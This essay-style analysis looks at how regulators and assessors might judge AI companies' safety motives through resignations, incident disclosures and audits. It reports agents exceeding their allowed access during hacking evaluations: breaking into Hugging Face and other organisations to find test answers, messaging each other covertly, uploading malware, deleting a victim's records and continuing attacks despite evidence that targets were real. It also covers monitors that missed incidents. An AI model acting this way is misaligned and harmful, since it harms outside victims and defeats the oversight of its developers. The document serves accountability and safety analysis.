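The public hears about protest resignations but not about how many safety researchers a company employs, and a company that employs none will have no such resignations. Suppose Aldmoor employs 200 safety researchers and 3% of them resign in protest each year, while Brayfield employs 20 and 10% of them do. The public hears of six protest resignations at Aldmoor and two at Brayfield, although a researcher at Brayfield is more than three times as likely to resign in protest.

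Recruitment makes this worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Anthropic has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company, so it has probably attracted people who worry about AI and will be bitterly disappointed by a decision that lets them down. Someone who joined Brayfield for the salary would not mind the same decision.

Some employees stay because they think the company is careful, some because they think it is careless but hope to improve it, and some because they need the visa or are waiting for their shares to vest. The most worried tend to leave first, so internal complaints can fall as the culture gets worse. A drop in complaints after a wave of resignations is a bad sign unless the company fixed what people were complaining about.

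Some critics have a grievance, such as a lost argument about resources, a missed promotion or a falling-out with a manager. Their claims call for other evidence but shouldn't be ignored, because people who raise unwelcome concerns are also more likely to miss promotions. The best check is whether they wrote down the same concern before the dispute began. For example, if an employee was fired in June, an email they sent in March about skipped tests is much harder to discount than an interview they gave after leaving.

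Open disagreement can make a good company look worse than one whose staff stay quiet. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reply embarrassed Anthropic, but a senior employee who expected punishment would have kept quiet. The Code treats the freedom to challenge decisions as a sign of health.

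Some made-up rates show how a public resignation and the remaining staff's response might combine as evidence. Suppose that in a given year at least one researcher resigns in public protest at 30% of safety-motivated companies and 40% of merely compliant ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so a resignation lowers the estimated probability that a company is safety-motivated from 30% to 24%. Now suppose that, after such a resignation, serving staff publicly agree with the critic at 40% of the safety-motivated companies and 20% of the others. That ratio is 2, so their agreement raises the estimate from 24% to 39%, which is higher than it was before the resignation.

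The second ratio is a guess and could easily be lower. A company gives up little by letting staff speak, particularly if it competes for researchers who value candour. Anthropic's tolerance would be stronger evidence if the company had also changed something Hubinger objected to.

An assessor can correct for much of this by interviewing everyone who leaves a safety job, including those who leave quietly. Suppose 30 people leave in a year, two assessors spend two hours with each, and writing up each interview takes another four hours. That adds up to 240 hours, or six working weeks, and costs about $60,000 at the rate used earlier for culture assessors. The company would have to supply the names and release people from any agreement that stops them from talking. The assessors should ask everyone the same questions: whether they had ever wanted to delay a release, whom they told, and what happened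 next. People who left for a better salary have less reason to exaggerate in either direction, so their answers may be the most useful.

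## What a company does after an incident

When an AI model does damage, its developer has to decide within days how thoroughly to investigate and whom to tell. These decisions leave dated records, and the victim often has its own, so an assessor can check a company's account of an incident more easily than a former employee's impression of the company's culture.

The assessor needs to find out how soon the company discovered the failure, whether it told anyone before it had to, whether it blamed a person or examined the system, whether it looked for similar cases, and whether it made any change that required a sacrifice. A merely compliant company will also do well on these questions when the law or the threat of exposure forces it to, so the assessor needs to know what the law already requires.

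### What companies have to report

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
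| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved, so a company can delay them by not investigating. Signatories must also analyse the root cause. California requires much less. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces the law's usual fines, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes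 that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

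OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, and California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until someone has investigated it, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. They also warn that companies that volunteer details will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concluded that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the state published its own recommendations for new AI safety legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader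 With Framework*).

The narrow definition is bad for public safety but useful to an assessor. California's law probably required almost none of what AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, so their choices about what to disclose are better evidence of motive than they would have been under a stricter law. European law may have required more. If the Code's five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to send the European AI Office a confidential report by 25 July.

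### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give most of the dates. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in an internal system. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity knocked out the internal system on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

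The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it understood what had happened, but 24 days after an alert that could have led it to stop the evaluation. The staff on call had some excuse, because a hacking test inevitably produces suspicious activity. But OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It already used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many models, but had not extended this to the evaluations involved. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

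The quick announcement is weak evidence of motive because OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. Suppose admitting an incident costs a company $50 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it costs $200 million. A purely selfish company will admit the incident whenever the chance of exposure is above 25%. Hugging Face had already told the FBI, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so the chance of exposure was probably far higher.

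OpenAI's later disclosures are more informative. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the signs from May and June. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). When Hugging Face published a 23-page report a week after the announcement, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). The full account came on 26 August.

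That account included the late-May sighting and the 27 June decision, which embarrassed OpenAI and which Hugging Face could not have discovered. Disclosing them counts only moderately in OpenAI's favour, because the same facts might have come out in court. By early August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

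OpenAI's account names no culprit and examines in detail why the agents misbehaved. It has much less on why people let the evaluation continue, which matters more for judging safety culture. An assessor should ask the staff who were on call in June what they thought would happen to them if they stopped a run because of an alert that turned out to be false.

OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' work for similar cases and found that agents had also used exposed passwords to enter a few accounts on other services. It gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, enough access to publish their own report.

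The changes were expensive because OpenAI paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. A new rule for the most severe alerts is cheaper but may reveal more in the long run. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but now somebody has to justify continuing. A regulator could ask for the log of severe alerts and count how often staff paused the work.

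OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives a more careful account, in which OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor criticised fragmented regulation without naming the bill. Either way, the request is weak evidence of motive. OpenAI was already adopting such monitoring, so the new duty would have required little extra work from it and would have bound its rivals too.

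### Four companies and one contractor

A second group of incidents allows a fairer comparison between companies. Irregular, a security firm, builds hacking exercises for several AI developers. Some of its exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and a fictional target had the same name as a real company. As a result, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations. The cause was much the same each time, so differences in the companies' responses are less likely to come from differences between the incidents.

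| Company | How it found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic's own post, 30 July |
| Meta | Irregular told it | A press report on 5 August, which Meta confirmed that day |
| Google | Irregular told it | A newspaper investigation, which Google confirmed on 18 September |

OpenAI disclosed its own incident with Irregular on 4 August, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.

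Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a fast search. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It had identified three incidents by 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. Anthropic had been much slower to notice the problem. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic did not find a fourth, from January, until August.

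Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic could have told the victims and Irregular and said nothing in public, as Google did for about seven weeks. Its post is therefore better evidence of motive than OpenAI's announcement. But self-interest could also explain the post, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, other clients of Irregular might have exposed the problem, and the post let Anthropic list how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

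Further study ruled out one of those differences. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun the most worrying case, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public site, and had given the model clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also reported in September that a model in another incident had deleted a victim's records, which it had not mentioned in its July post.

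The correction did Anthropic more harm than the original post because it replaced a flattering explanation with a damaging one. But METR was about to investigate the same incidents and might have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had also found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, so some of the credit belongs to the prospect of an outside review.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. An assessor should check the date of each measure before counting it as a response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a month-long freeze on changes to training environments and the transfer of about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but both began before the July review. They show what Anthropic did without a public scandal, which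 is arguably better, but not how it reacts to one.

Meta's statement, quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, began with "a misconfiguration by Irregular". This was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it does not explain why Meta had to learn from a contractor what its own model had done. Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with its partner, but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta promised a full retrospective, which an assessor could judge by how much it covers Meta's own monitoring.

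Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google told the three victims and federal authorities but at first chose not to tell the public, because its model had done no damage. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and that Google compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers find and report security flaws.

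Google had reasonable grounds for staying silent. The victims knew about the incident, Irregular was fixing its exercises, and Anthropic had already warned the industry in its post, so another announcement would have protected few people. The comparison with a bug bounty is a weaker argument, because companies that offer bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not.

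Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment and said the model stopped once it realised the companies were real. Anthropic had reported a similar stop by one of its models in July. When its researchers reran that case, the model continued the attack more often than not, and Anthropic wrote that the original stop may have been luck. Three runs are therefore weak evidence for Google's conclusion, and it is worth asking whether Google did similar experiments.

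Suppose a company has a 30% probability of being safety-motivated, and guess that 60% of safety-motivated companies would publish an incident like these without being asked, compared with 30% of merely compliant ones. Publishing then raises the probability that the company is safety-motivated to 46%, and staying silent lowers it to 20%. If exposure is nearly certain, as it was for OpenAI in July, perhaps 95% of safety-motivated companies and 90% of merely compliant ones would publish, and publishing raises the probability only to 31%.

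### Whether companies that confess also improve

A company could admit to an incident to look responsible and then change nothing. The best evidence on this comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Companies normally have to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not, before and after the disclosures. The facilities that reported violations later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from them, and Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this. Matching similar facilities makes the comparison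 fairer, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as new management, caused both the reporting and the improvement.

Two of their other papers complicate the result. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, so many confessions were partly a reaction to pressure. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep them if they were under heavy surveillance or had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor record of compliance.

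For an assessor, the circumstances of a disclosure therefore matter as well as the disclosure itself. Nobody has tested whether AI companies behave like factories, but if they do, Anthropic's unprompted post in July should predict more lasting change than Meta's or Google's confirmation of a press report. The finding about surveillance is a reason to keep watching all of them, including those that admit to incidents.

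Companies can also disclose selectively. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned paperwork. An AI company could likewise build a reputation for candour by publishing only small mishaps. One check is to compare a company's disclosures with what outsiders have found. In August, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's testing.

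### Why incident counts mislead, and what aviation does instead

OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, and Anthropic disclosed four break-ins at real organisations. These counts measure different things, and the two companies searched different records in different ways, so the twentyfold difference does not mean that OpenAI's agents are twenty times as dangerous.

The number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how much it searches. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six, so Anthropic could honestly have reported that it found nothing. With 10,000 runs, the chance would have been 36%. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, which is much more reassuring than a report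 of no incidents from a company that had checked only 1,000.

A regulator could adjust each company's incident count for how well its monitoring works. To measure this, it could plant 50 staged incidents in each company's test records. Suppose Aldmoor's monitors catch 40 and Brayfield's catch five. If Aldmoor reports eight real incidents that quarter and Brayfield reports three, the true numbers are probably closer to 10 and 30. The adjustment works only if the staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

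Aviation developed a different solution after a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes, and it generally waives penalties for people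 who promptly report an unintentional violation.

NASA warns against using the number of confidential reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Airlines get better estimates from flight recorders, which register every hard landing whether or not the pilot reports it. The AI equivalent would be to run the same detection software over every developer's test records, and to use confidential reports to learn why things went wrong.

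Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that laws could let AI companies anonymise and combine their reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an incident's details could easily reveal which one was involved. Anonymous reports would also lack the information an assessor needs to tell Aldmoor from Brayfield. The assessor could instead look at how each company responds to other companies' reports. If a pooled report described a misconfigured test, Aldmoor might search its own records that week, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement, while Brayfield might wait for its contractor to call.

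## Audits and embedded assessors: access, independence and cost

An outsider can't tell whether Aldmoor searched its records promptly, or whether Brayfield waited for a phone call, without seeing those records. Auditors get temporary access to a company's documents, systems and staff. Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Both can examine the ordinary decisions that never led to an incident or a resignation, but what they report also depends on who chose them and what the company lets them publish.

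### Checking reasons against records

An auditor can compare a company's published reasons for releasing a model with what people wrote before the release. Suppose Brayfield's risk report says no further testing was necessary because the score fell just short of the threshold. The auditor finds that two months before the test, managers had promised customers a release date, and that someone drafted the sentence about the score before the score existed. A worse result might not have stopped the release. At Aldmoor, the auditor finds a message that the head of research sent on the day the engineer raised the suspicion, asking for three more weeks.

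The auditor can also list every delay that safety staff requested in the past year and find out what happened to each request. Safety staff can be wrong, so a refusal is less revealing than who made the decision and whether they answered the argument or only cited the schedule.

Comparing the safety tests a company planned with those it finished can show how it handles deadlines. Suppose Brayfield and Aldmoor each planned 40 tests for each of their last three models. Brayfield finished 38, 31 and 22, and kept every release date. Aldmoor finished at least 37 each time and moved two release dates. Both companies' published reports could accurately describe the tests they finished, so a reader would need the original plans to see the difference.

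METR has done some of this work at Anthropic. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, reviewed a draft of an internal review, and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic's judgement of its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey may have been an honest way to judge them, but readers who knew about it would probably put less weight on the conclusion.

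METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The finding shows that the public report was misleading, but doesn't explain why. Anthropic may have wanted to keep useful facts from competitors, or to avoid alarming people. An auditor could find out which by reading the drafts and asking who made each cut.

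### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much the auditor must take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe these differences.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
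| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | How well the company as a whole manages risk | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Wide access to systems and decision-making, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test for deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

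The proposed access includes the inside of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. An auditor needs more of each at higher levels. Governance records and interviews matter most for judging motive, but computing records are useful too. If a company's leaders call safety their first priority but give safety researchers 1% of the chips, that allocation is better evidence of their priorities than the statement.

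An AAL-1 audit could confirm that Aldmoor and Brayfield ran the same tests and got the same scores, which would not help tell them apart. An auditor could expect to read the minutes of the meeting about the odd score only at AAL-2 or above. Even at AAL-4, the auditor would know only what the company did under the law, and would have to infer what it would do without the penalty.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks. They say governance and safety culture change more slowly and so suit periodic deep assessment. Evidence about motive should therefore stay useful for longer than test scores, at least while the same people are in charge.

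### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the usual system, in which each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. For the other half, picked at random, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

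Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

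By a rough calculation, the new system would raise the chance that a plant with a clean report met the particulate limit from 44% to 80%. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 59 did not. If all 41 got clean reports under the old system, so did 52 of the 59 violators, which means that 41 of the 93 plants with clean reports complied. If the 80% reduction applied evenly, about ten violators would still get clean reports under the new system, and 41 of about 51 plants with clean reports would comply.

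Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful at plants under the new rules. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who chose them, who paid them and who might check their work. A regulator that looked for auditors of good character but still let the plants hire them would have left most of the problem unsolved.

The researchers made most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Some judgments about an AI company are also harder to check than chimney smoke, which a second engineer can measure again. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether managers gave a safety objection a fair hearing, so repeat checks would work best on facts, such as how many planned tests a company dropped. A regulator could have a second team reconstruct one decision in five without seeing the first team's account, and look into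 any large differences.

Random assignment would also be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer. But a regulator could draw lots among as few as three qualified auditors and pay them through a levy on developers. Bova and colleagues propose withholding money from private regulators who miss unsafe conduct, which follows the same logic as Gujarat's accuracy bonus.

### The arrangements of late 2026

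AI companies still choose their own assessors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had started. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

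On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope of METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

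| Assessor | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement | Publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information |
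| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
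| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some of what it learns |

Only the METR team at Anthropic has a remit broad enough to check whether managers keep their word. As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could succeed without helping an outsider judge OpenAI's motives, though they may well find dangerous models.

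The right to publish matters less if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment came from a separate project with broader redaction rights, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. This is a serious concern, because a report that helped every laboratory speed up could do more harm than good. Redaction would worry readers less if a regulator or a board committee saw the full text. Transluce, for example, will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's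 board.

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR and Transluce do not depend on a fee. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access and free use of their models, and it uses some of this for its own research. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has other business with Anthropic to protect.

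An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no real check because Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. OpenAI can end its arrangements by letting its pilots expire. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and OpenAI then decides whether to go ahead with anything longer. An assessor that wants to continue has some reason to soften its criticism in the first report.

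### Whether granting access is informative

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. Because all four did so, an outsider could learn little about any one of them from its decision to give access. The companies have since signed the White House accord, which commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, so an outsider would now learn more from a company's refusal than from its agreement.

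Differences in the terms are more informative. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, though no law required it to. If 50% of safety-motivated companies and 20% of merely compliant ones would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the estimated probability that a company is safety-motivated from 30% to 52%. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good commercial reasons to look trustworthy. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. If Anthropic gave up its veto because of bad publicity, the ratio should be lower.

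OpenAI's terms can be read more generously than its critics allow. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of work and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Starting with short pilots is a sensible way to find problems. But Altman had promised employee-like access two months earlier, and Anthropic had by then shown that a company could grant something close to it. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote that he had asked colleagues why they were still haggling over access Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

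A company's reaction to a critical report from an outside assessor is a better test of its motives than its decision to invite the assessor in. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration came out in early November, when Anthropic was planning to list its shares later that month. If Anthropic keeps METR on with the same access a year from now, that will be stronger evidence that it is motivated by safety than the announcement in October.

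### Verification bodies in federal law

Two proposals in Washington would write outside evaluation into federal law. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification bodies for audits and leave the power to suspend development with the commerce secretary. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

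Auditors' licences matter because a regulator can take them away. An unlicensed auditor that flatters its clients risks its reputation with the public, but may improve its reputation with the companies that hire it. But if only two organisations qualified for a licence, developers would have to queue for audits, and a regulator would hesitate to disqualify either organisation.

Accounting went through a similar reform. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also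 want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Under rules like Congress's, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing other business with it.

Making audits compulsory would remove whatever evidence volunteering for one now gives about a company's motives. But it would also give assessors evidence about companies that would otherwise have refused, which is much more useful.

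### What an audit costs

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, but it would pay for a whole line of business. A small team would cost far less. At the $10,000 a week per person assumed earlier for culture assessors, six people cost $3.1 million a year. If they also take two hours a week from each of 100 employees, that time adds $2.6 million at the same rate, for a total of $5.7 million a year.

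Delay can cost much more than either. An audit that held up Aldmoor's release by one week would cost the company up to $50 million. Auditors can mostly avoid this by studying the previous release while the company prepares the next one, although they then find problems later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored their safety team. A fixed deadline would stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely while it fixes things.

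Each person with access is also another way for secrets to leak. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes how Anthropic limits this risk by withholding the design of its models and separating the METR team from METR's other staff. Suppose a theft would cost Aldmoor $2 billion, and each outsider adds a one-in-10,000 chance of it each year. Six outsiders then add an expected cost of $1.2 million a year, bringing the yearly total to $6.9 million.

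That would be about 0.07% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, but 23% for one earning $30 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art, which would ease the burden. But an assessor would then have much less evidence about the motives of smaller developers, including some that may soon be large.

### When a deeper audit is worth its price

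Suppose a regulator must decide whether to supervise a company closely or trust it for a year with decisions that no rule covers. Close supervision costs $50 million, mainly through delay. Trusting a merely compliant company costs $150 million more than supervising it would. By the threshold formula from the worked model, the regulator should trust a company only if it is more than 75% likely to be safety-motivated (150/(150 + 50)).

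A light audit costs $1 million. Safety-motivated companies pass it 80% of the time, and merely compliant ones pass it 40% of the time. A pass therefore raises the probability that a company is safety-motivated from 30% to 46%. The regulator supervises the company whatever the result, so the $1 million is wasted if the audit is meant to guide how much to trust the company.

A deep audit costs $6.9 million. 90% of safety-motivated companies pass it, but only 5% of merely compliant ones do. A pass raises the probability that a company is safety-motivated to 89%, which is high enough for the regulator to trust it. Of 100 companies audited, on average 27 safety-motivated ones pass and save $50 million each, while 3.5 merely compliant ones pass and cost $150 million each. The net gain is $825 million, or $8.25 million per company, slightly more than the audit costs.

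This result is easily overturned. If coaching raises the pass rate of merely compliant companies from 5% to 15%, a pass raises the probability that a company is safety-motivated only to 72%. The regulator then has to supervise everyone again, and the $6.9 million spent doesn't help it decide which companies to trust. If misplaced trust could cost $1.5 billion, even the original audit would be too weak, because the regulator would need to be about 97% sure of a company before trusting it.

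Audits can also pay for themselves by finding dangerous flaws. If a deep audit has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that would have done $1 billion of damage, it is worth $10 million for that alone, whatever the company's motives. Regulators will usually have better reason to order audits to uncover dangers than to judge motives, and can treat evidence about motive as a bonus.

### Rehearsed answers, captured auditors and paperwork

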